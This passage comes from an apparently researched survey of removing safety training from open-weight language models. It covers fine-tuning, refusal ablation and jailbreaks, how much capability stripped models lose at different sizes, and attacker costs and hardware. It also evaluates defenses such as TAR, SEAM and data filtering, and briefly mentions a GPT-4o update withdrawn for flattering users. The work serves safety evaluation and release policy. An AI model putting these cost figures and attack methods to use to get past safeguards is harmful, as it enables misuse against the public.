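*TamperBench* covers more models than any of these studies, but its design makes it hard to compare how much capability the models lose. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with up to 8B parameters, 16 of which had no special defense against the removal of safety training. For most methods, they made 40 attempts on each model with different settings and reported the most harmful result among those that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%.

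With this utility cap, the results show how harmful a model can get while remaining useful after its safety training is removed. Every one of the 21 models reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 by at least one method. But the results don't show how hard it was to reach those scores. If 35 of 40 attempts ruin an 8B model and only 5 of 40 ruin a 70B model, but the best surviving attempt on each scores 0.85, both models appear in the results as 0.85.

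The selection also ignores differences in capability loss below the cap. It ranks an attempt that scores 0.86 and loses 9% of the model's ability above one that scores 0.85 and loses 1%. The losses of the selected versions may therefore be larger than the smallest loss at which someone could have removed each model's safety training.

A 10% cap also allows the smallest models to lose a much larger share of their real ability, because guessing alone scores about 11% on MMLU-Pro. Under the cap, a model that starts at 59% can fall to 53%, losing about an eighth of its score above chance, while a model that starts at 15% can fall to 13.5%, losing more than a third.

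When Hossain and colleagues raised the cap on capability loss from 10% to 20%, harmfulness increased further, with marked jumps for Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 4B. The 10% cap had excluded more harmful versions of those two models because they lost more capability than it allowed. The size between them, 1.7B, showed no such jump, which suggests that capability loss varies unevenly with model size rather than declining steadily as models grow.

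With no cap on capability loss, the attempt with the highest harmfulness score could leave the model badly damaged. Full fine-tuning took Qwen3 8B from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a loss of about 85% of its score above chance. An attacker who looks only at compliance could do this much damage without noticing. Removing an 8B model's safety training doesn't require such a large loss, though, because the same model reached a harmfulness score of 0.81 within the cap when Hossain and colleagues trained an adapter instead.

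Across the 48 combinations of model and method, larger gains in StrongREJECT were only loosely associated with larger losses on MMLU-Pro, with a rank correlation of −0.39. (At −1, the ranking by gain in harmfulness would match the ranking by loss exactly.) Because a given gain in harmfulness doesn't come with a fixed loss of ability, a patient search often finds a way to remove refusals with little loss.

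StrongREJECT favors larger models because it rewards specific and convincing answers. Averaged over the malicious methods, the base versions of Qwen3 0.6B and 8B scored 0.76 and 0.84, although they refused similar shares of requests (12% and 10%). The smaller model looked safer because its answers were less specific and convincing. Hossain and colleagues caution against reading lower scores as resistance to the removal of safety training. The same caution applies to capability cost, since the 0.6B model wrote worse even before fine-tuning.

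Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary experiments on two larger models. With adapters trained on harmful examples, Qwen3 32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3 8B, and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for Llama 3 8B. With a second method, which adds jailbreak phrases to the training examples, Qwen3 32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.89. The researchers conclude that safety training is about as easy to remove from larger models as from their 8B counterparts.

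If large models lose less capability, more of their attempts should stay within the cap, and the best of those should score higher. The Llama result fits that prediction, but other explanations fit it equally well. The 70B model writes better to begin with, and it may also have refused less often. The score can't exceed the share of requests answered, so 0.93 means the model refused at most 7% of them, while 0.83 allows up to 17%. The larger models also had 30 attempts per method instead of 40, on a smaller set of examples than in the main experiments. Measuring the capability cost would require the MMLU-Pro scores of all attempts at both sizes, including the failed ones.

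### Ability during the run

Most studies test a model before and after fine-tuning and at no point in between. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, tested eleven models of up to 8B every 100 steps during training. At each point they calculated:

tamper resistance = (1 − WMDP biology accuracy) × average accuracy on three general tests

The general tests were MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC (a set of school science questions). Each model's score is the area under this curve over the whole run. Dahlgren and Muhamed find that this score "appears uncorrelated with parameter count". Among the Qwen3 models, the 1.7B version scored highest (0.334), followed by the 4B (0.284) and the 0.6B (0.277). The Llama models scored 0.194 at 1B, 0.320 at 3B and 0.316 at 8B. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which is smaller than the 8B models, had the highest score overall (0.358).

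The score depends on a model's starting capability as well as on how much it loses, so this doesn't show that the capability cost is unrelated to scale. Hazardous knowledge lowers the score and general ability raises it, and a larger model usually has more of both. A model that gets 50% on every test and loses nothing during the run scores 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, while a stronger model that gets 80% on every test and also loses nothing scores 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16.

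The training also had a different purpose. Dahlgren and Muhamed trained on biology texts and conversations to see whether fine-tuning could restore hazardous knowledge that a developer had removed, and they didn't measure refusals. The undefended models had never lost such knowledge, so their results show forgetting during narrow fine-tuning and are closer to the controlled experiments on forgetting than to stripping.

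Small differences in the ranking mean little. Each test had only 100 questions, and changing one training setting moved Llama 3.1 8B's score by 0.022. That is several times the difference between the 3B and 8B Llama models, or between the 0.6B and 4B Qwen3 models.

The curves are more useful than the single score because ability and safety didn't decline steadily in Dahlgren and Muhamed's runs. Some models declined and then temporarily recovered, so how much a model appears to lose depends on when training stops. If an 8B model is in a dip at the last step and a 70B model has just come out of one, testing only at the end would suggest that the larger model loses less, but testing 100 steps earlier might have suggested the opposite.

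## Evidence from frontier-size models

The largest open-weight models of 2026 are far bigger than almost anything in these experiments. According to *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as Llama 3 70B. The main before-and-after result for fine-tuning above 72B parameters is a small loss of writing quality in Llama 3.1 405B. That model uses all its parameters for every token, while Kimi K3 and most of its rivals are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of theirs.

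Developers and government institutes have the hardware to test models of this size. But they mostly want to know whether a model stripped of its safety training would be dangerous, and they can find that out without measuring how much ability it lost.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the larger one to estimate the worst that someone could do with it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Developers had usually reported how often the released version of a model refuses unsafe prompts, which is weak evidence of what the model can do once an attacker has altered it.

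The OpenAI team trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the better ones. For biology, they compared the resulting model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse. For cybersecurity, they compared it only with o3.

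The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on three of four internal biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though some of its leads were small enough to be noise. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison understates what those models could do with the same fine-tuning.

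The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. No model succeeded without hints in simulated networks that require a chain of steps. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" capability in either field. OpenAI uses "High" for abilities that would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

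Wallace and colleagues write that, with mild tuning of the training settings, they could bring refusals close to 0% and maintain performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They don't give scores from before and after fine-tuning alongside this claim, and the phrase "mild tuning" suggests that some settings did more damage than others.

Scores would help, because GPQA is a small test and its results are noisy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran GPQA's hardest subset on another large model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model scored 91.4%, with an error of 2.0 points. Two independent runs with that much noise can differ by about 5.5 points by chance. Performance described as "maintained" could therefore have fallen by as much as it did in some of the 8B models.

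The biology scores can't show whether removing refusals reduced the model's ability, since the extra biology training may have hidden a loss. Wallace and colleagues trained another version of gpt-oss only to stop refusing, and its scores are more useful. The original model rarely refused on three of the four internal tests, so a lower score on those would mostly reflect lost ability. But the tests are narrow, and one has just 52 questions. For a model scoring about 50%, an unpaired comparison on that test can reliably detect only a loss of 27 points or more.

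METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of which it considered urgent (METR, 2025). One of the six was to report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, and to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. None of the urgent recommendations was to report general capability scores before and after fine-tuning. This is mostly reasonable for a release decision, because the fine-tuned model's score already reflects any capability lost in training. But clumsy training could make the worst case look milder than it is.

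### Other large models in 2026

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, came closer to a comparison across sizes. In July 2026 it released Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with 975B parameters. It has also released Inkling-Small, which has the same architecture and 276B parameters. For *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. It concluded that neither variant offered help with such tasks beyond what existing open-weight models provide.

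Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports a fine-tuning test at two sizes above 100B parameters, but it doesn't include general scores for the variants with refusals removed. Its results on more than 20 benchmarks are all for Inkling as released. The company found that removing refusals did not reveal substantially greater capability, which is consistent with the variants having lost either nothing or a few points.

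Government institutes have tested large open-weight models without first removing their safety training. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. CAISI said it tested the model only with its refusals intact, and called its misuse results a lower bound because those refusals could be removed.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, also covers only the released model. Kimi K3 attempted the hacking tasks without anyone first removing its safety training, and so did GLM-5.2 in CAISI's exploit-development tests. Any capability lost by removing safety training hardly matters for this kind of misuse, because nobody needs to remove the training first.

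Shi, Chen and Shen detected no change in capability after refusal ablation on a 320B model, but they did not test fine-tuning (*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, company report, Continuum AI, September 2026).

### Total and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Inkling's router picks 6 of 256 experts, and two more experts process every token. As a result, the model uses only 41B of its 975B parameters for any one token.

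| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 5B |
| Inkling-Small | 276B | 12B |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 405B |
| GLM-5.2 | 744B | 40B |
| Inkling | 975B | 41B |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B | 32B |

Total and active parameter counts can rank models in opposite orders. Inkling has more than twice as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but about a tenth as many active ones. If active parameters determine how much a model forgets, the evidence up to 70B covers every mixture-of-experts model in the table, because they all have fewer active parameters than Llama 3 70B. On the same assumption, gpt-oss-120b is smaller than Llama 3 8B, so OpenAI's study hardly tests the effect of scale.

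Whether total or active parameters better predict forgetting depends on why models forget. If they forget because they run short of storage, as in the experiments by Marek and colleagues, total parameters should matter more, because all the experts hold information. Sparse use may also protect the experts, since fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may barely change the experts that those examples seldom use. In Inkling, the average expert processes about 2% of tokens, excluding the two experts that are always active.

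If interference causes the capability loss, a model's total parameter count is a poor guide to the size of that loss. The parts of the model that process every token, such as the attention layers, have no such protection, and a change there affects everything the model does. The argument from width also depends on the number of dimensions in the model's internal representations, which adding experts doesn't increase. Fine-tuning could also disturb the router, which ordinary models don't have. The model might then send a question to the wrong experts even if it still has the knowledge to answer it.

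The length of pretraining is just as ambiguous. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives Inkling's training data as 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. That is 46 tokens per total parameter, compared with 214 for a 70B model trained on Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, but about 1,100 per active parameter, five times the 70B model's figure. Inkling should therefore be unusually robust to fine-tuning if total parameters are the right measure, and rather fragile if active parameters are.

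Bethune and colleagues' formula doesn't help choose between the two parameter counts. For 30 million tokens of arXiv papers, it predicts a rise in loss of about 0.064 if Inkling is treated as a 41B model and 0.060 if it is treated as a 975B model. That difference is too small to mean much, because the formula was fitted to far smaller models, none of them mixtures of experts.

A direct test of whether active or total parameter count matters would need two models trained on the same data, with the same active count and very different totals. No pair in the table qualifies. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that Inkling is close to GLM-5.2 in active size despite having 231B more parameters in total. But that is only about 30% more, and the models come from different companies. Inkling and Inkling-Small differ by a factor of about 3.5 in both counts,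 so comparing them can't show which count matters. They would still make a good test of scale, because Inkling is larger by either count.

### The analogy with jailbreaks

In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that the average jailbreak tax, the capability a model loses when jailbroken, fell from 33.1% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. This result is about jailbreaks, so it may not show that larger models lose less capability when their safety training is fine-tuned away.

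A jailbreak doesn't change a model's weights, so its full ability returns with the next ordinary question. Much of the capability loss during a jailbreak seems to come from the effort of following a complicated prompt, which more capable models handle better. A model whose safety training has been fine-tuned away can answer a plain request. Its losses come from the changed weights, so being good at following prompts wouldn't repair them.

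The models in that comparison are also ordered by capability, and Anthropic has not published their parameter counts. A more capable model may be larger, or it may have had better data or more training. The last step can't reflect a difference in size, because it compares Opus 4.6 with the same model given more time to think. The result makes it somewhat more plausible that the effect of fine-tuning away safety training varies with capability, but it can't replace measuring that effect directly.

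### Long reasoning and multi-step tasks

No published study has fine-tuned away the refusals of several models above 100B parameters and compared how much capability they lose on long reasoning or multi-step tasks. People use the largest models for these tasks, and this fine-tuning lowers smaller models' scores more on tests that require written reasoning than on multiple-choice exams.

A capability loss too small for an exam to detect can greatly reduce success on tasks with many steps. Suppose that stripping lowers a model's chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98.5%. Its score on one-step questions falls by half a percentage point, but its success rate on a 50-step task with no chance to correct mistakes falls from 61% to 47%. Real models correct some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect unless stripping has also damaged that ability.

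It is unclear whether larger models would lose more or less capability than smaller ones. They may be better at recovering from errors, which would reduce the loss. But they can also attempt longer tasks, which give a slight fault more opportunities to do harm. The jailbreak experiments give slight reason for concern, although the analogy to fine-tuning is still loose. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% of its performance on average under a selection of jailbreaks.

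Existing tests could measure the capability cost of removing safety training. For example, UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 attempted it without having its safety training removed, so refusals would not distort the starting score, and any later drop would be a real loss of ability. However, the model finished the task in only one of ten attempts, so a version without safety training that never finished would not show a loss of ability. The average number of steps completed, 17 for the original model, would be a more sensitive measure.

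The two Inkling models would suit a comparison across sizes. Researchers could fine-tune away each model's safety training until both comply with harmful requests at the same rate, repeat each run several times, and rerun the benchmarks that Thinking Machines has already published for Inkling. Inkling scores 63.8% on Terminal-Bench, which tests multi-step command-line work, and that is high enough for a substantial drop to be visible.

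## What this means for the economics of stripping frontier-class models

Anyone who wants a powerful model without refusals must pay to remove them, pay for hardware to run the model for as long as anyone uses it, have the skill to do both, and accept some loss of capability. A larger model may lose less capability than a smaller one and still be the worse choice, because it costs far more to run.

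### Removal, running and skill

The published prices for removing safety training are low, but they are for models that now count as small. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues stripped Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200, which covered renting one GPU and generating the training examples. In 2024, Volkov stripped Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on one GPU, for under $2.50. That price leaves out the examples, which came from earlier projects, so it isn't directly comparable with the $200. Volkov credits better algorithms for cutting the time removal takes from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

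A careful attacker may need more than one run. Hossain and colleagues made 40 attempts per model with most methods, and 40 runs at $2.50 each would cost $100. Almost anyone could therefore afford to search for settings that leave a 70B model's abilities intact.

Removal is also a one-time cost, and most users of a popular model pay nothing because someone else has already paid it. Volkov's method produces an add-on file of less than 100 MB, which anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can attach to it. If 1,000 people share a file that cost $200 to make, the average cost is 20 cents per person. Twenty days after Meta released Llama 3 70B, someone published a good stripped version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

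Sharing the file doesn't make the model any cheaper to run. The weights have to fit in GPU memory, and how much they need depends on the number of bits that store each one:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 140 GB (2 GPUs) | 70 GB (1) | 35 GB (1) |
| 1,000B, such as Kimi K2.5 | 2,000 GB (25) | 1,000 GB (13) | 500 GB (7) |
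| 2,800B, such as Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB (70) | 2,800 GB (35) | 1,400 GB (18) |

The numbers in brackets are the fewest 80 GB GPUs that can hold the weights, with no allowance for the text the model is working on. Training an adapter needs little more memory than this. Lermen and colleagues put the requirement at 70 to 80 GB for a 70B model stored in 8 bits, which scales to between 1,000 and 1,140 GB for a trillion parameters. Volkov cites a much higher figure for training all the weights, over 780 GB for a 65B model, or about 12 GB per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would need about 150 of these GPUs.

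Volkov's $2.50 for 45 minutes is at most $3.33 per GPU-hour. At that price, running a 70B model continuously on one GPU costs up to about $2,400 a month, and running a trillion-parameter model on 13 GPUs costs up to about $32,000. These figures are rough because newer GPUs have more memory and rental prices have changed since 2024. But even one month of running the larger model costs far more than any published price for removing safety training.

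Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 32B parameters for each token, so it does less than half as much arithmetic per token as a 70B model that uses all its weights. Each answer can be cheap on a busy server with many users, but one person with a few questions a day pays for 13 GPUs that mostly sit idle. Large stripped models are therefore more economical on shared servers, where the company that owns the hardware has some chance of noticing misuse, whereas nobody has that chance when an 8B model runs on a home computer.

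Even on a rented server, running a model on demanding work can cost more than removing its safety training. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organization Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. That is about five times what Lermen and colleagues spent on stripping a 70B model.

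Skill matters most at the largest sizes. Dombrowski and colleagues, a professional research team, had to write separate training code for Llama 3.1 405B, and they never produced a good version of the model with refusal ablation. A trillion-parameter model spread over 13 GPUs is probably even harder to work with. But if one competent group succeeds and shares the result, everyone else needs only the skill to run the model.

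### Choosing between a small model and a large one

Suppose a small model scores 0.60 on some task after stripping and has lost nothing, while a large model scores 0.80 before stripping. If the large model loses a share c of its score, it stays ahead as long as:

0.80 × (1 − c) > 0.60

This holds until c reaches 25%. More generally:

break-even loss = 1 − (small model's score after stripping / large model's score before stripping)

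The incentive to strip large models therefore doesn't depend on the capability cost falling with scale. If both models lose 10%, they score 0.54 and 0.72, and the large model keeps the same relative lead. If the small model loses 5% and the large one 20%, they score 0.57 and 0.64, so the large model is still ahead although its capability cost is four times as high. In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, the 70B and 405B Llama models lost at most about 13% of their score. (On a four-option test, a fall from 0.80 to 0.60 is 25% of the raw score but 36% of the score above guessing, so the break-even point has to use the same measure as the loss.)

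The break-even point depends on how far apart the two models start. On the WMDP biology questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 73% and the 405B version 85%, so the larger model could lose up to 14% of its score before falling to the smaller one's original level. On easy trivia questions they started at 93% and 97%, so a 4% loss would erase the larger model's lead. The 405B model lost 5 points there after fine-tuning on harmful examples and the 8B model lost 1 after refusal ablation, leaving both at 92%. An attacker with easy requests therefore gains nothing from the larger model, and the only reason to strip a frontier-class model is to do tasks that small models can't.

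Running costs can change which model is the better choice. Suppose that each attempt with the large model costs ten times as much as one with the small model, and that a task has several steps which must all succeed. The small model gets each step right with probability 0.60. The large model does so with probability 0.80, or 0.72 if stripping reduces that by 10%. The table gives the average cost of one success as a multiple of the price of a single small-model attempt.

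| | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (0.60) | 1.7 | 13 | 165 |
| Large model, no loss (0.80) | 12.5 | 31 | 93 |
| Large model, 10% loss (0.72) | 13.9 | 52 | 267 |

For short tasks, the small model is cheaper even though it fails more often. For ten-step tasks, the large model is cheaper only if stripping lowers its success rate per step by less than 5.6%. That limit rises to about 16% for 20 steps and approaches 25% for very long tasks. In this middle range, a capability loss that shrinks with scale would affect which model an attacker chooses.

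This calculation assumes that a failed attempt wastes only money. But an attacker who breaks into a network and fails halfway may alert the owner and lose the chance to try again. The success rate then matters more than the price, which favors the large model.

Small models also keep catching up with larger ones. Volkov points out that Llama 65B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 3.8B all score about 68% on MMLU, although Phi-3 is 17 times smaller than Llama 65B. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer GPUs match the frontier within a year. Someone who can wait may therefore get the same ability from a model that is much cheaper to run.

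More training data per parameter probably explains part of that progress. Epoch AI reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022. If longer pretraining makes models more fragile, as Springer and colleagues found, newer small models may lose more capability when stripped than older models of the same size. Under the break-even formula, the large model could then also lose more and still break even.

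### How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

The value of a stripped model also depends on how close open-weight models are to the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

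The gap may be wider than that. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison by the WeirdML benchmark team, found that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Doubling Epoch AI's figure would give about eight months. However, private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often access open models through outside providers, some of which may serve degraded versions.

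In July 2026, Britain's AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag closed ones in cyber capabilities. It found GLM-5.2, from June, about level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks, and with Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer attacks in simulated networks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier internal tests. Epoch AI used its cyber index to estimate a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. CAISI gives no lag in months but judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" on cyber tasks.

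All these figures describe models as released. Stripping adds to the lag if it lowers ability. On Epoch AI's index, 8 points corresponds to four months, so a stripped model that lost 2 points would fall roughly one more month behind. The added lag could be longer for multi-step work, where the lag in AISI's tests is already longer and a small loss of ability has more chances to spoil the result.

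A short lag between closed and open-weight models leaves defenders little time. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, they would match those two between August and November 2026. AISI also found open-weight models much cheaper to run than closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

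Some models can be misused without first removing their safety training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without refusing, so that kind of misuse requires only running the model and knowing how to use it.

### Defenses that try to make stripping expensive

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so a defense can only make removing it more trouble than it is worth. Some defenses try to make removal more expensive. Others try to make it do more damage to the model's capabilities, or to reduce the dangerous knowledge an attacker could recover.

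TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, is intended to raise the cost of removing safety training. During training, it repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack, measures how harmful the attacked copy has become, and adjusts the original weights to make the next attack less effective. A second part of the training objective is meant to preserve the model's harmless answers.

Self-destructing models are designed to lose capability when someone fine-tunes away their safety training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes one such method, SEAM, which trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless answers point in opposing directions. Each step that makes the model better at harmful answers then makes it worse at harmless ones, through the same kind of interference that makes narrow networks forget.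 An attacker would get a model that complies but is no longer much use. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues doubted that an earlier self-destructing method would extend to general language models and noted that it required a lot of computation.

Another method, SDD (self-degraded defense), also tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Hossain and colleagues' benchmark is a good test of SDD because of its utility cap. If SDD worked, the versions within the cap should still refuse. But for both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, those versions' average StrongREJECT score under malicious methods was within 0.04 of the undefended model's, so attackers could remove the refusals without triggering the damage.

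Hossain and colleagues tested seven defenses on three 8B models. Booster, CRL and RSN-Tune did no better than SDD on the same two models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%, below the rate for random guessing, yet harmfulness after stripping still averaged at least 0.70.

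They also tested a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that TAR's developers had published. Its worst-case harmfulness after stripping was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, the best result among the published defenses they examined. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Failure to follow the answer format accounts for 8 of those 27 points, and wrong answers account for the rest. This loss affects every honest user and is larger than the 10 points Halloran's 8B model lost on MMLU when it was stripped.

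Some of the defenses' failure is due to their settings. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defenses against a much weaker attack, a short fine-tuning run with very little harmful data. Booster then cut the harmfulness of attacked Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but reduced that of the base version of Llama 3 8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against a full-strength attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or more in every case. These defenses may therefore be more useful against accidents than against attackers. CRL, for example, reduced harmfulness after ordinary fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change average harmfulness after malicious fine-tuning.

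Kuo and colleagues found that SEAM offers limited protection against refusal ablation, because its trap depends on the attacker following a gradient and refusal ablation doesn't involve one. On Llama 3.1 8B, SEAM reduced the attack's success rate only from 85% to 73% on one set of harmful requests and from 97% to 93% on another. The attack also hardly affected general ability, lowering the SEAM model's MMLU score by 1.5 points, from 63.0% to 61.5%. Installing SEAM had already lowered the score by 5 points, from 68.0%.

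TAR held up better against ablation, which succeeded 26% of the time on the first set of requests, but the TAR model scored only 47.4% on MMLU. In a second experiment, with a different setup but the same 8B model and kind of requests, ablation succeeded against TAR 83% of the time. Kuo and colleagues propose a new defense that simulates ablation during training. In the second experiment, it reduced ablation's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR reduced fine-tuning's success rate to 43%, from 77% without a defense, and ablation's to 67%.

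Defenses against fine-tuning generally do worse in outside tests than in their developers' own. Casper and colleagues write that papers on new defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result others have confirmed is several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but they consider that unclear.

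### Do defenses weaken with scale?

If larger models lose less when stripped, defenses that rely on damaging the model might also weaken as models grow. Kuo and colleagues provide the nearest evidence, from Llama models of three sizes:

| | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation succeeds, no defense | 68% | 59% | 85% |
| Ablation succeeds, SEAM | 38% | 41% | 73% |
| Ablation succeeds, TAR | 16% | 22% | 26% |
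| Loss of answer quality from TAR itself | 21% | 12% | 9% |

With SEAM, the success rate rises from 56% of the undefended model's at 1B to 86% at 8B. With TAR, it rises from 24% to 37%, then falls to 31%. This is weak evidence that defenses fail more often in larger models, because Kuo and colleagues tried more edits on models with more layers and counted a request as answered if any one of them worked, so the 8B model faced the most attempts. TAR's result at 8B also changed so much with the setup that differences of a few points between sizes mean little.

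The last row shows the relative fall in a score that compares answers to harmless requests with reference answers. TAR caused a smaller fall at each step up in model size, which suggests an advantage for larger models. If larger models tolerate a defense better, as they may tolerate stripping better, a developer could apply more of it for the same loss of quality. The developer would still have to pay for the training, and TAR simulates several attack steps for each training step.

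Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Kuo and colleagues tested a defense on a model above 8B parameters, so the idea that such defenses weaken with scale is untested for frontier-class models. A good test would apply the same defense to an 8B and a 70B model from one family, give attackers the same number of attempts on each, and report how much capability each model loses from the defense and then from the attack.

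### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. This doesn't make refusals any harder to remove, but it leaves the stripped model with less dangerous knowledge. In the break-even example, a filtered large model that scores 0.50 on hazardous questions is less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered small model that scores 0.60, even if stripping doesn't lower the large model's score. Filtering by one developer has a limited effect, though, because attackers can switch to an equally strong model whose developer didn't filter.

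Casper and colleagues find mixed evidence on filtering training data. Filtering has greatly reduced knowledge of biological threats in some models. One method needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. The version OpenAI tried for gpt-oss was ineffective. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, so it is unclear what a developer could remove to hinder attackers without also hindering defenders.

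An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge. Filtered models have withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, more than most other defenses, but a model that lacks knowledge of biological threats can still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper. Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether such a model with a search tool does as well on complex real tasks as one that learned the subject in training. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. If they do, a filter that works for a 7B model could leave enough data for a trillion-parameter model to learn the subject.

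### Testing and restricting releases

Since current defenses don't stop a determined attacker, the main decision is whether to release the weights at all. Lermen and colleagues recommend that developers test what fine-tuning can do to a model before they release it, because they can't withdraw it afterward. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

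Such tests are still uncommon. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release, though Thinking Machines has since tested Inkling in a similar way. Testing a smaller model from the same family is cheaper, but the results could be misleading. If stripping damages larger models less, a developer who sees an 8B model badly damaged could underestimate the danger of the 400B model in the same family. Developers therefore need to do a competent job of stripping the model they plan to release.

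Some researchers would go further and keep the most capable weights private. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three levels of access. Models for learning would have open weights, models for research and development would require registration as they become more capable, and only vetted organizations could use frontier models, through controlled access. They argue that an evaluation of the released model is weak evidence about its altered versions, which the developer can no longer monitor or update.

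Toh and Jain would have independent bodies assign the levels, based partly on whether a model's safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that no current model's would, so the decision would depend almost entirely on capability, autonomy and intended use. The proposal would also need international support, because the leading open-weight models in these comparisons, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, come from Chinese companies that an American or British restriction would not bind.

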